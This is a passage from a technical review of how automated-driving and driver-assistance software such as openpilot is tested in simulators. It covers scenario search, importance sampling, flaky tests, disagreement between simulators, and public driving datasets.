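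A simulator needs to match a particular car more closely for testing than for training. In training, many details can be wrong as long as the skill carries over to the road. When training its policy, comma randomly varies steering delay, wind and other effects so that the policy can handle whatever a real car does. A test has to be right about the particular car, because a lane-centring function that passes with a delay of 0.1 seconds may weave with 0.3. Good driving after simulated training therefore shows that the simulator was useful for training, but not that its test results are correct. To show that they are, testers have to run the same software through matching situations in the simulator and in the car, including some that it fails.

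## Building scenes in a simulator and searching them for failures

Recorded drives contain few collision courses, so engineers looking for missed activations usually build dangerous situations themselves. In a simulator, they can place a pedestrian behind a parked van, choose when she steps out, and repeat the run with the car going 5 km/h faster. Nobody gets hurt, and the car isn't limited to a recorded path. But the engineers have to supply everything a recording would have provided and choose which of the countless possible runs to carry out.

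### What the simulator computes

A simulator advances the scene in short time steps. At the start of each step, it holds the road, the weather, and the position, speed and heading of every road user. It uses this information to calculate the signals the tested car's sensors would produce, for example by drawing a camera image or tracing lidar beams to the nearest surface. The driving software processes the signals and returns steering, throttle or brake commands. A vehicle model then calculates how the car moves, and the other road users move by their own rules. The next step begins from the updated scene.

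Simulators differ in how much of this they calculate in detail. CARLA, an open-source simulator popular in research, produces camera and lidar signals and treats the car as a rigid body with forces acting on it. BeamNG.tech uses soft-body physics, in which the car's structure can bend. CarMaker, from the German company IPG, concentrates on the car's motion. *A Needle in a Haystack* (Weber, Thiem and Konigorski, 2021) describes set-ups that couple it to a separate program for the surrounding traffic. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) lists studies that used PreScan, another commercial simulator, to test collision warning, emergency braking and adaptive cruise control.

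Simpler simulators leave parts out to save time. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) pairs CARLA with a fast simulator that gives the driving software the exact positions of obstacles, so perception cannot fail. The fast simulator moves the car with a bicycle model, which treats each pair of wheels as one and assumes that the car goes exactly where the wheels point. The heading then changes by v × tan(δ) / L radians per second, where v is the speed, δ the steering angle and L the wheelbase. At 25 m/s, with a steering angle of 2° and a wheelbase of 2.7 metres, this gives 0.32 radians per second and a sideways acceleration of about 8 m/s². The simulated car takes this bend on any surface, whereas a real car might just manage it on dry tarmac and would slide on a road that allows only 4 m/s².

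The length of a simulation step also matters. Sorokin and colleagues set CARLA to steps of 0.15 seconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels 2.1 metres in one step, and the emergency brake from the earlier example has to act in the last 0.87 seconds before impact, which is fewer than six steps. *A Formal Safety Characterization of Advanced Driver Assist Systems* (2022) describes a simulation of openpilot that ran 100 steps a second.

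openpilot is awkward to simulate because its processes run by a real-time clock and exchange messages whenever they are ready. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, gave it the simulator's clock and forced its control programs to run one after another, so that they could repeat a run. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Multi-Sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems*, noticed that a busy computer could delay the sensor data enough to change whether the car crashed. Once they had made the communication synchronous, they reran 200 scenarios and got the same outcome every time. The price is the same as in software replay: the delays disappear from the test, and so do the faults that delays cause.

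### From a description to a single run

Engineers first describe a scenario in a sentence, such as "a slower car in the next lane moves in just ahead of the tested car", which they call a functional scenario. A logical scenario replaces the sentence with parameters and their ranges, and a concrete scenario fixes one value for each parameter. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (Ničković, 2026) includes a fourth level, the abstract scenario, which puts the sentence into a formal language that a program can process. The paper traces the scheme to PEGASUS, a German research project on testing automated driving.

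Sorokin and colleagues describe a cut-in by four parameters. The table uses the same four with illustrative values.

| Parameter | Logical scenario | One concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the tested car | 20–35 m/s | 30 m/s |
| Speed difference between the cars | 0–15 m/s | 10 m/s |
| Gap when the cut-in starts | 5–60 m | 35 m |
| Duration of the cut-in | 1–4 s | 2 s |

If the tested car holds its speed during the two seconds of the cut-in, the gap shrinks from 35 metres to 15. If the emergency brake reacts only then, the sensing and braking delays mentioned earlier take another 0.37 seconds, or 3.7 metres. The car then has 11.3 metres in which to remove a speed difference of 10 m/s, which takes a deceleration of 10² / (2 × 11.3) = 4.4 m/s². It can easily brake that hard on dry tarmac, but not on a road that allows only 4 m/s². If the cut-in starts at 28 metres instead of 35, the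 required deceleration is 11.6 m/s², more than an ordinary car can reach. Because a seven-metre change in one parameter can make a crash unavoidable, the chosen ranges largely determine how many runs fail.

Zhong, Tang and colleagues sort scenario parameters into five layers: the road, its signs and signals, temporary changes such as roadworks, the road users and their movements, and the weather and light. The cut-in scenario above varies only the road users. A function that handles every such cut-in in clear daylight may still miss one against a low sun, and more runs over the same four parameters would not reveal that failure.

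Engineers take scenarios from expert knowledge, such as standards and specifications, or from data. Weber and colleagues expect recorded traffic to better capture the variety of ordinary driving, and accident data to be better for finding cases where a system fails. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) describes a method that builds templates from the categories in crash records, such as road type and the vehicles' movements before the crash, and uses a language model to turn the written accounts into simulated scenes. Crash records show that such events happen, but they seldom contain second-by-second speeds and gaps, so the pipeline or its users still have to set them.

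### Grids and searches

The simplest way to choose runs is a grid. Ten values for each of the four cut-in parameters make 10,000 combinations. A cut-in run in CARLA averaged about 28 seconds in tests by Sorokin and colleagues, so the grid would keep one computer busy for more than three days. With ten parameters at ten values each, it would take about 9,000 years. A grid over a few parameters shows engineers where the function fails, and they can compare that pattern with the physics. But it doesn't test the values between its points, and the share of points that fail is not a crash rate, because the grid contains as many cut-ins at 5 metres as at 50, however often each occurs on the road.

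A search uses the results of earlier runs to choose later ones. To do this, the program needs a danger score, a number for how close a run came to an accident even when none happened. In one of Sorokin and colleagues' scenarios, a pedestrian crosses a straight road ahead of the tested car, and the search varies the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the distance at which she starts to walk. It begins with 20 runs spread across the ranges of these three values. The program then selects the runs that brought the car closest to the pedestrian at the highest speed, mixes their parameters and changes them slightly to create the next 20 runs. It repeats this for three hours. A run fails if the moving car comes within a metre of the pedestrian.

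The team ran this search six times in each of four ways on Autoware Mini, an automated driving system. One version learned to predict danger scores so it could skip some CARLA runs. The team's own method learned to predict when the two simulators would produce the same verdict, and used the fast one only in those cases.

| Where the search ran | Average runs in three hours | Failures confirmed in CARLA | Share |
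|---|---|---|---|
| Fast simulator only | 663 | 17 | 3% |
| CARLA only | 360 | 76 | 21% |
| CARLA, with some runs replaced by predictions | 310 | 164 | 53% |
| Fast simulator or CARLA, chosen for each run | 410 | 247 | 60% |

The share of failures ranged from 3% to 60% across the rows, although the software, the scenario and its three parameters were the same in each. The share depends on how well the search finds failures and cannot be converted into a rate of hitting pedestrians. Betschinske and colleagues distinguish microscopic risk, which a system poses in one particular scenario, from macroscopic risk, the average rate of harm on the road. A search gives evidence about microscopic risk.

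Finding a single failure is often enough for fixing software, because a reproducible failure gives a developer something to investigate, however rare it is. A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence, because the score guiding it may have led it into the wrong region or it may have run out of time. Norden and colleagues add that methods accepting any failure tend to return exotic ones, which give developers little idea of what to repair first.

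Testers can also find failures by altering runs that ended safely. In *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Naziri and Stocco (2025) searched harmless CARLA runs for moments when another road user nearly crossed the tested car's path. They reran the seconds around each moment with a different vehicle or steering angle for the nearest road user. This exposed 129% more failures than picking moments at random. The tested systems were again fully automated, but a near miss is just as useful a starting point for testing an emergency brake.

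Most searches look only for missed activations. To find false ones, engineers need a score that rises when the car brakes hard although it would not have crashed otherwise. A campaign built only from dangerous scenes leaves false activations almost untested. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety*, for example, includes only 18 harmless cases in its simulated lead-braking trials. Wang and colleagues at Li Auto score both kinds of error in one simulator. The car follows a recorded drive until the emergency brake triggers, after which a model fitted to real braking data determines its motion. The score measures how much the braking helped in accident recordings and how severe the needless braking was in ordinary drives.

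### Estimating how often a failure happens

To estimate how often a system fails, engineers draw runs at random from a model of real traffic, in which ordinary gaps between vehicles are common and tiny ones are rare. The share of runs that fail estimates the failure probability in that traffic. The relative error of this estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of failures, so reducing it to 10% takes about 100 failures.

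If the function fails in one run out of 100,000, seeing 100 failures takes about 10 million runs. At 28 seconds a run, one computer would need nine years. Importance sampling shortens this by drawing the runs from a different distribution, in which dangerous scenes are much more common, and correcting for the change afterwards. A failure in scenario x counts as

w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

where p(x) is the probability of the scenario in the traffic model and q(x) its probability in the distribution that the engineers actually used. They add up the weights of all failed runs and divide by the total number of runs.

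Suppose the new distribution makes every failing scenario 10,000 times more likely. One run in 10 then fails, and each failure has a weight of 1/10,000. In 1,000 runs the engineers see about 100 failures, whose weights add up to 0.01. Dividing that by 1,000 runs gives a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. The answer and its precision are the same as before, but the runs take only eight hours.

This works so well because all the weights are equal. Suppose instead that one of the 100 failures belongs to a kind of cut-in that the new distribution made only 100 times more likely. Its weight is 1/100, about as much as the other 99 failures together. The weights now add up to 0.0199, and the estimate doubles to 2 in 100,000. Without that one run, the estimate would have stayed at 1 in 100,000, and the engineers would have had no reason to doubt it. A common way to measure the effect of unequal weights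 is to divide the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. Here the result is 3.9, so the 100 failures give about as much information as four with equal weights.

Weights quickly become uneven when the sampler changes something at every time step, because the ratios multiply. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Maneuvers* (2016), an early use of the method for cars, makes the driver ahead accelerate and brake more violently than real drivers do at each step, then reweights the results. Over 100 steps, a ratio of 0.9 at each step multiplies to about 0.00003, and a ratio of 1.1 to about 14,000. Much of the work in this field goes into choosing distributions that keep the weights from becoming too uneven.

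A poorly chosen sampler can produce many crashes but almost no information. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) includes, for comparison, a sampler that detects the vehicle ahead with 50% probability at each step. If the real detector missed 1% of frames, independently of one another, a run with 50 misses in 100 steps would have a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. Even a million such crashes would have almost no effect on the estimate.

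The sampling distribution must also cover every region where the system fails, a condition stated in *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025). If the sampler never generates a stationary vehicle, the estimate omits failures in front of stationary vehicles, and the results don't show the omission.

Even perfect sampling cannot correct a wrong traffic model. If close cut-ins are five times more common on real roads than in the model, and all the failures involve close cut-ins, each failure's weight is a fifth of what it should be. The engineers then report a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 when the true rate is 5 in 100,000. Running more simulations only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong rate.

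### openpilot in CARLA

Norden and colleagues applied this approach to openpilot in 2019, in what they describe as the first independent evaluation of a complete commercial system of this kind. In each run, openpilot drove for up to ten seconds on a one-kilometre stretch of simulated highway, among five other cars controlled by a neural network trained on human driving. The weather, the cars' starting positions and speeds, and the other drivers' behaviour varied between runs. Describing these variations took 426 parameters, far too many for a grid search. A run failed if the time-to-collision fell below 0.1 seconds, which means a crash or a very near miss.

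The study used adaptive multilevel splitting to find the failures. The program starts with 450 random runs, ranks them by their smallest time-to-collision and discards the safest. It replaces these with altered copies of the more dangerous runs, keeping the changes consistent with the traffic model, and repeats this until the runs reach the failure threshold. The failure probability is the product of the shares of runs kept in each round. If half the runs were kept each time, 13 rounds would lead to an event with a probability of 1 in 8,192. A second sampler, trained on the failures from this procedure, needed about a hundredth as many runs as plain sampling for the same statistical confidence.

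openpilot failed in about one run out of 10,000, or once every 1,250 miles. The reference value came from 160,000 plain runs. At that rate they would contain about 16 failures, which alone leaves a range of roughly 800 to 2,200 miles.

The larger doubts are about what the simulation left out. CARLA had no radar model at the time, although most cars with openpilot used radar to help detect vehicles. The team also ran openpilot without its driver monitoring, which switches the system off when the driver looks away, and no simulated driver could take over. openpilot had by then driven more than 10 million miles on public roads. At the simulated rate of one failure per 1,250 miles, that would mean 8,000 crashes or near-crashes, but the researchers knew of no publicly discussed incidents. Drivers probably account for much of the difference. comma had claimed in 2018 that drivers took over about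 once an hour, and 1,250 miles takes 28 hours at the simulated speeds.

The traffic model is open to doubt too, particularly its weather. Under the formulas in the study's appendix, it rains in 42% of the runs, and the sun is as likely to be within 10° of the horizon as in any other 10° band. Low sun and rain were the two main conditions in which openpilot failed. Separate failure rates for each kind of weather would have let readers adjust the results for their own climate.

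The failures are more useful than the rate. In one, low sun blinded the camera. The perception software correctly reported high uncertainty about the position of the car ahead, but the planning software did not account for it and used an estimated position that had shifted too far forward. The vehicle then accelerated into the car.

Zhong, Zhang and colleagues tested a later version, openpilot 0.8.5, on a CARLA set-up with both camera and radar. They looked for fusion errors, crashes that happen because the software relies on the wrong sensor. This version ignored any vehicle that the camera reported with a confidence of 50% or less, whatever the radar measured, unless the car was moving slowly and close to another vehicle. In one run a cyclist cut in 2.9 metres ahead. The radar placed him at 3.9 metres, but the camera's confidence was low, so openpilot treated the road as empty and hit him.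 In another run, the camera's confidence in a car blocking the road was 49.9%, just under the threshold.

The search ran on a straight local road and a curved highway, with six other vehicles and 500 runs in each campaign. Its score rewarded a small distance to the vehicle ahead, a crash, and a large share of the last 2.5 seconds in which one sensor was right but the combined result was wrong. To confirm the cause, the team reran every crash with a rule that always picked the more accurate sensor, which is possible only in a simulator, where the true values are known. If the crash disappeared, they counted it as a fusion error. They found more than 150 fusion errors, some of them with a second fusion method that they also installed in openpilot. Depending on the road and the fusion method, the full search found 23–65% more fusion errors than the better of two simpler searches, one random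 and one without the sensor term in its score.

 

The team then changed the fusion method to give radar more weight and to track vehicles that were starting to cut in. This avoided at least half of the errors in every group. They tested the change only on crashes they had already found, so nobody knows how many needless stops it would cause. Radar can mistake a metal bridge for a vehicle, and requiring the camera to detect the vehicle too guards against that.

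In both studies the fault was in how two parts of the software worked together, so a test that checks each process separately, such as process replay, could pass every part.

*A Formal Safety Characterization of Advanced Driver Assist Systems* also tested openpilot in CARLA with added radar results. When the vehicle ahead was stationary, openpilot avoided almost no collisions at 4.5 m/s (16 km/h) or faster. More recently, *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) describes closed-loop CARLA runs that use misleading lane appearances to test openpilot's lane centring rather than its braking. comma has replaced the driving model several times since the older studies, so the failures they found do not describe the current release.

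### Coverage and when to stop

Coverage is the share of a list of possibilities that the tests have reached, so it depends on what is on the list. Programmers count the lines of code that ran. *Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) distinguishes coverage of scenarios, of the situations a car can be in, and of requirements. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues divided the road into 30 stretches and the speed range into 10 bands, and treated two crashes as distinct if the car's speed along the road differed by at least one band.

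The coverage reported for the cut-in grid depends heavily on how it is measured. A thousand random runs over the grid's four parameters will include all ten values of each parameter and practically all 600 combinations of values for two parameters, but just under 10% of the 10,000 combinations of all four.

To measure coverage of failures, Sorokin and colleagues grouped the failed runs of all four search methods by features such as the smallest distance and the hardest braking, then counted how many groups each method had reached. In the pedestrian scenario, their own method reached 94% of the groups and the CARLA-only search reached 60%. The groups come only from failures that at least one method found, so the percentages don't account for kinds of failure that all four missed.

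Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, set a sensible requirement for any coverage measure: two sets of tests with equal coverage should give similar results. Covering every pair of values does not meet this requirement, because two sets can both include every pair while only one includes the combination of four values that causes a crash. According to *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026), researchers still regard meaningful coverage as an open problem, and there is no accepted rule for when to stop testing.

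The proposed stopping rules depend on tolerances that the tester picks. *Make Full Use of Testing Information* (2025) describes a search of a three-parameter cut-in scenario that stops when two indicators pass their thresholds, which happened after 2,750 runs. One indicator had passed its threshold of 0.9 several times before that, at points where comparison with a full grid showed that the search was still inadequate. The second indicator prevented an early stop. Running the full grid was feasible only because there were three parameters.

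*WM-Cov* (2026) proposes ending testing when, over a recent window of runs, coverage has almost stopped growing, hardly any new kinds of failure appear and the estimated failure rate has a narrow uncertainty range. If an undiscovered kind of failure occurs in one run out of 5,000 and the window is 500 runs long, there is about a 90% chance that it won't occur in the window, so the rule would usually let testing end without finding it.

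A more basic problem is that coverage is measured against a list that someone has written. ISO 21448 separates known dangerous scenarios from unknown ones, and tests over a parameter list mainly address the known ones. According to Betschinske and colleagues, the standard recommends exploring real roads and long-term fleet testing for the unknown ones.

### Whether a generated scenario could happen

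A generated scenario must first be physically possible. Cars must not overlap at the start, and a lorry must not accelerate like a motorcycle. Naziri and Stocco reject a replacement vehicle that does not fit the gap between its neighbours, but they consider their other changes realistic because CARLA permits them. They draw the new steering angle at random from the simulator's whole range, so this weak standard allows a passing car to swerve at full lock, which real drivers hardly ever do.

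A crash also reveals a fault only if the car could have avoided it. Li, Sifakis and colleagues accept a test case only if at least one safe way of driving exists from its starting state. For the cut-in with a speed difference of 10 m/s, the car needs 3.7 metres for the delay and 6.25 metres to brake at 8 m/s², so the gap at the end of the manoeuvre must be at least about 10 metres. Cut-ins that start less than 30 metres ahead belong in a separate count, which can measure how much the function reduces the impact speed.

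Li, Sifakis and colleagues argue that a system that passes the most critical avoidable cases will also pass the easier ones, so far fewer tests would be needed. They found serious defects in four open-source automated driving systems by testing such critical cases. But the inference is risky for emergency braking. The 75 collisions that the function in *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* missed were slow approaches to a stopped vehicle, which are physically among the easiest to avoid.

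A scenario that is possible and avoidable may still be too rare to matter much. Norden and colleagues rank failures by their probability in the traffic model, so that developers can fix the most common ones first. Engineers can also look for similar manoeuvres in recorded traffic, but finding none does not prove that the manoeuvre never happens. If no comparable cut-in appears in 100,000 km of recordings, by the 3/n rule the true rate could still be as high as three per 100,000 km.

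## Whether simulators and datasets agree with one another

A simulated test can pass on one run and fail on the next, and its result can also change in a different simulator. The score of a whole system can change with the recordings used or with the scoring rule. Three questions are easily confused: whether one simulator repeats its own results, whether two simulators agree on the same test, and whether a score on one dataset carries over to another. A yes to one does not settle the others. For example, a simulator with a wrong tyre model can produce the same wrong stopping distance on every run.

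### Repeating a test in the same simulator

Software engineers call a test flaky if it passes on some runs and fails on others with no change to the software or the scenario. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) measured how common this is in two simulators, CARLA and BeamNG. They ran each randomly generated test ten times, mostly with fully automated systems. They fixed the random seeds they could control and ran both simulators in synchronous mode, in which the simulation advances only on command from the test program. The table shows the share of tests whose verdict changed between runs.

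| Driving system | Simulator | Tests | Leaving the lane | Too close to a vehicle | Too close to a fixed object | Not reaching the destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA's autopilot | CARLA | 1,000 | 6% | 7% | 16% | 4% |
| Pylot (separate modules) | CARLA | 1,000 | 1% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| TransFuser (one neural network) | CARLA | 100 | 40% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| BeamNG's autopilot, small town with traffic | BeamNG | 1,000 | 67% | 74% | 33% | 23% |
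| BeamNG's autopilot, empty single-lane road | BeamNG | 1,000 | 1% | – | – | – |

The last two rows use the same simulator and the same autopilot, so the difference between 67% and 1% comes from the scene and how it is scored. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports a similarly low rate, 1–5% depending on how failure is defined, and discards the flaky tests. Lane-centring tests on an empty road may therefore need few repeats. Emergency-braking tests need other road users, and a single run of such a test is much less reliable.

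Synchronous communication made the openpilot runs of Zhong, Zhang and colleagues repeatable, but it was not enough for Amini's team. Two of the team's researchers watched all ten runs of 40 flaky tests to see what changed. In one test, the street vanished from under the car. In 11, a vehicle became unstable, for example by spinning on the spot. In the remaining 28, every run looked like ordinary driving, but the car hit another vehicle in some runs and not in others, or stopped for no apparent reason. Engineers therefore can't remove most of the flakiness by deleting the runs that look wrong.

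Running each test once also misses most of the failures. Over ten runs per test, Pylot came too close to another vehicle at least once in 66 of its 1,000 tests, but a single run of each test found only 19 of them. According to the study, only two of the 66 failed all ten times.

In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin looked for the moment at which repeated runs start to differ. They drove Bench2Drive's 220 routes ten times each in CARLA with TransFuser++, a successor of TransFuser, and 1,000 generated routes ten times each in MetaDrive, a simpler simulator. In CARLA, 96 routes (43.6%) produced different numbers of violations from run to run, and 46 of these produced at least three different outcomes. In MetaDrive, only three routes did. The study counts a route as flaky even if its verdict never changes, for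 example if it has one collision in some runs and two in others, so the 43.6% is not comparable with the table above.

The same study found that two CARLA runs were less than 10% similar after 12 seconds. This figure exaggerates the difference, because the measure multiplies together the similarities of every set of sensor readings and every driving command. Twelve seconds gives 480 factors, so an average similarity of 99.5% per item is enough to bring the product down to 10%. A more useful finding is that in 217 of the 220 routes the runs had already diverged within the first three sets of sensor readings, which suggests that the cause is the way CARLA sets up a scene.

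Small early differences can determine whether a serious crash occurs. In one run of a motorway cut-in, the neighbouring car accelerated ahead of the tested car and cut into its lane, causing a severe collision. In another run, it was still behind when it cut in, the collision was milder, and the tested car finished the route. Ten runs of this scenario produced six different outcomes. Across all flaky routes, collisions with vehicles and instances of driving too slowly varied most in number, while the counts for red lights and pedestrians hardly varied.

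Goff and colleagues also ran their lane-centring comparison in MetaDrive, so chance variation in the simulator probably had little effect on it. But the network Osikowicz's team tested there used simple lidar readings, whereas openpilot needs camera images, and rendering these can introduce variation.

CARLA runs on a game engine, and *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) explains that developers design such engines primarily for performance. To draw images quickly, parts of the program run in parallel, and the order in which they finish can change. This order matters because computers round results: in standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the sixteenth decimal place. Two simulated drivers who react to each other can amplify even a difference this small. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical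 Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) also names physics, rendering and concurrency as causes of varying results. It adds that CARLA 0.9.15, the version used in the study, has a known fault in its collision detection. A later release is meant to make traffic more repeatable.

An overloaded test computer can cause errors. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (Fu, Seemann and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of openpilot, Apollo and Autoware.Auto, another open-source system, in the LG SVL simulator. When the graphics processor was too weak to run both the simulator and the driving software, a video frame could drop out, and the software then missed one or more objects. The team moved the simulator to a separate machine and kept the graphics processor below 60% load. The paper doesn't report how often frames dropped out. In an emergency-braking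 test, an error caused by the test bench in this way could look like a missed activation. A real car's computer can also run out of capacity at a busy junction, so engineers should repeat the scene on the car's own hardware before they dismiss the failure.

### How many runs are enough

Osikowicz and colleagues recommend running at least 30 scenarios ten times each as a check before the main experiment. If each run takes five minutes, the check takes 25 hours. Scenarios that keep producing new outcomes need more runs.

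Ten runs can reveal a very unstable test but are too few to establish a pass. If a function fails a scenario in a fraction p of runs, the chance of ten passes in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰, which is 35% for p = 0.1. With 95% confidence, ten passes rule out only failure rates above 26%, and ruling out rates above 5% takes 59 runs without a failure.

Results for a flaky scenario are best reported as a count with its uncertainty, such as three failures in ten runs, which gives a 95% interval of 7% to 65% for the failure rate. Comparisons between software versions are just as uncertain. If the old version of an emergency brake fails two runs in ten and the new one fails five, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about a third of the time if the versions were equally good. Repeating many scenarios helps more than repeating one. The report should also give the simulator version, the computer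 and the random seeds.

Engineers searching for faults can reasonably keep the worst result from repeated runs of a test, as Amini and colleagues did, but those estimating a failure rate have to use the average. The worst of ten runs exaggerates how often a failure happens, because a test that fails in 5% of runs has a 40% chance of failing at least once in ten.

To save time, the same team trained a classifier to predict from a single run whether a test was flaky, and reran only the tests it predicted to be flaky. Compared with a simple rule without a classifier, this method needed 51% fewer simulations for Pylot and 17% fewer for CARLA's autopilot, but 6% more in BeamNG. The worst cases it found were about as bad as those found with the simple rule.

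Variation between runs of the same scenario can be useful. No real driver cuts in exactly the same way twice, so a scenario that fails three times in ten may show that the function is close to its limit. But engineers did not choose this variation and do not know whether it resembles the variation on real roads. They learn more by making the simulator as repeatable as they can and then deliberately varying the gap, speed and timing.

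### The same test in two simulators

*Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, by Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020), compares two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, on PeVi, a driver-assistance function from industry that detects pedestrians with a camera and warns the driver but does not brake. In every test, the car drives along a straight road while a pedestrian crosses from the right. Five numbers define each test: the car's speed (up to 25 m/s), the pedestrian's starting position along and beside the road, and the pedestrian's direction and speed.

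During a two-month research visit, the team moved the same PeVi model and search program from PreScan to Pro-SiVIC. To make the scenes match, they rebuilt the PreScan scene without buildings or pedestrian shadows and set similar light and sky in both. However, PreScan's pedestrian was a man who swung his arms as he ran, while Pro-SiVIC's was a woman who ran like a sprinter, in different clothes and in front of mountains. Pro-SiVIC also sent its data as messages every 40 milliseconds, and PeVi missed about one in five, so the team ran each Pro-SiVIC scenario 20 times and used the most common result.

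A search program was run 40 times in each simulator and produced 400 dangerous scenarios per simulator. Each set was then run in the other simulator. A scenario counted as a failure if the car hit or nearly hit the pedestrian and PeVi, the pedestrian-detection system, had not detected her.

| Scenarios found in | Failures in that simulator | Also failures in the other simulator | Same verdict in both, of 400 |
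|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan | 229 | 78 (34%) | 211 (53%) |
| Pro-SiVIC | 236 | 212 (90%) | 376 (94%) |

Two thirds of the failures found in PreScan did not recur in Pro-SiVIC, even though the totals for the two simulators were almost equal, at 229 and 236. In 45 of these 151 cases, PeVi detected the pedestrian in Pro-SiVIC. In the other 106, the car and the pedestrian no longer came close to each other.

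Those 106 cases are the most surprising, because PeVi cannot have caused them. It never brakes the car, so the same starting values should have brought the car and the pedestrian equally close in both simulators. The simulators must have moved them differently. At 72 km/h a car covers 4 metres in 0.2 seconds, so a slight difference in how quickly the pedestrian gets up to speed would be enough to change how close they come. This may also be why so few of PreScan's failures recurred in the other simulator, since the car was travelling faster than 68 km/h in most of them, but the study did not test this.

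The two simulators would also have led engineers to different repairs. In PreScan, most failures happened at high speed. In Pro-SiVIC, most involved a pedestrian walking faster than 1.17 m/s in a particular range of directions. The only pattern common to both was that every scenario at 72 km/h or more failed. A manufacturer using only one of the simulators would probably have found this limit, but could also have spent weeks on weaknesses that the other simulator would not have shown.

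The search program had selected scenarios that were already on the edge of a collision, where small differences matter most, so agreement on ordinary scenes would probably be better. Borg and colleagues also found that the distance to the warning zone in front of the car matched well across simulators, but time-to-collision, which came from the simulated sensor, often did not. They recommend using more than one simulator and choosing danger scores that depend as little as possible on a simulator's sensor models.

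*Two is Better Than One* (2023) introduces "digital siblings", two general-purpose simulators in which researchers test the same lane-keeping software separately. They merge the results, giving priority to failures that appear in both. The combined result predicted failures on a digital twin, a simulation built to represent one particular vehicle, better than either simulator did alone.

Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) compared simulators during the search for test roads in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*. Their method, MultiSim, runs every candidate road in two simulators and looks for roads on which the car strays far from the lane centre in both. They tested three lane-keeping systems on pairs of simulators drawn from Udacity, Donkey and BeamNG. Using two simulators is useful because results can differ between them. On one 70-metre road with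 three bends, the same software kept its lane in Udacity but left it in Donkey and BeamNG.

In the study, a failure is valid if it occurs in all the simulators. On average, 70% of the failures MultiSim found were valid, compared with 65% for digital siblings and 47% for a search in one simulator. More than half of the failures found in one simulator therefore did not occur in all the others. MultiSim also found up to 3.4 times as many valid failures as digital siblings, but digital siblings found their first valid failure sooner when the pair was BeamNG and Udacity.

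### What agreement between simulators proves

Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco assume that a failure in all three simulators reflects a real defect in the software. Whether that is reasonable depends on whether the simulators make independent mistakes. Suppose that half the failures found in one simulator are real and half are false, caused by the simulator's own flaws, and that a second simulator reproduces 90% of the real ones. If it reproduces only 20% of the false ones, then 82% of the failures that appear in both are real. But if the simulators share a wrong assumption, and the second also reproduces 90% of the false failures, then only 50% of the failures that appear in both are real, the same share as in the first simulator alone.

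Simulators often share assumptions, and matching them carefully for a comparison can add more. To compare PreScan with Pro-SiVIC fairly, the researchers removed buildings and shadows, so neither simulator could show whether a shadow hides a pedestrian from the camera. The lane-keeping searches vary the shape of the road, so agreement between them is evidence about bends but only weak evidence about worn lane markings or a crosswind. The digital siblings had to predict the behaviour of a third simulation, so that test could not reveal an error common to all three.

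Agreement on a pass is even weaker evidence than agreement on a failure, because a function will pass in both simulators if both leave out the same hazard. When simulators disagree, one of them may be right. In 38 scenarios, PeVi detected the pedestrian in PreScan but missed her in Pro-SiVIC. Borg and his co-authors describe Pro-SiVIC as specialized in accurate sensor models and PreScan as stronger on mechanics, so some of those 38 misses could be real detection failures. A rule that keeps only shared failures would discard them.

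Agreement between simulators is therefore a good way to decide which failures to investigate first, since it keeps engineers from spending time on the quirks of one program. For a release decision, it is safer to treat a failure in either simulator as unresolved until someone has explained it.

Flakiness complicates all such comparisons, as Lambertenghi and colleagues also note for simulation versus reality. If a test fails in 30% of runs, two runs in the same simulator will give different verdicts 42% of the time. Teams that compare one run from each simulator will therefore overstate how much the simulators disagree.

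### Why scores change from one dataset to another

Developers of driving software report scores on a few public collections of recorded drives. The main ones differ greatly in size and in the events they contain.

| Dataset | Amount | Sensors | Places | Eventful driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 5.6 hours, in 1,000 clips | 6 cameras, 5 radars, 1 lidar | Boston, Singapore | About 74% is driving straight ahead |
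| nuPlan | About 1,280 hours | 8 cameras, 5 lidars (released for part of the data) | Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh, Singapore | Mostly ordinary city driving |
| comma2k19 | 33 hours | 1 road camera, GPS, motion sensors, CAN messages | One motorway in California | Commuting |
| Waymo's end-to-end driving dataset | 12 hours, in 4,021 clips | 8 cameras | United States | Only situations that make up less than 0.03% of driving |
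| DriveE2E | 800 clips chosen from 100 hours | Roadside cameras; simulated car sensors | 15 intersections in Beijing | All at intersections, with eight kinds of driving behaviour |

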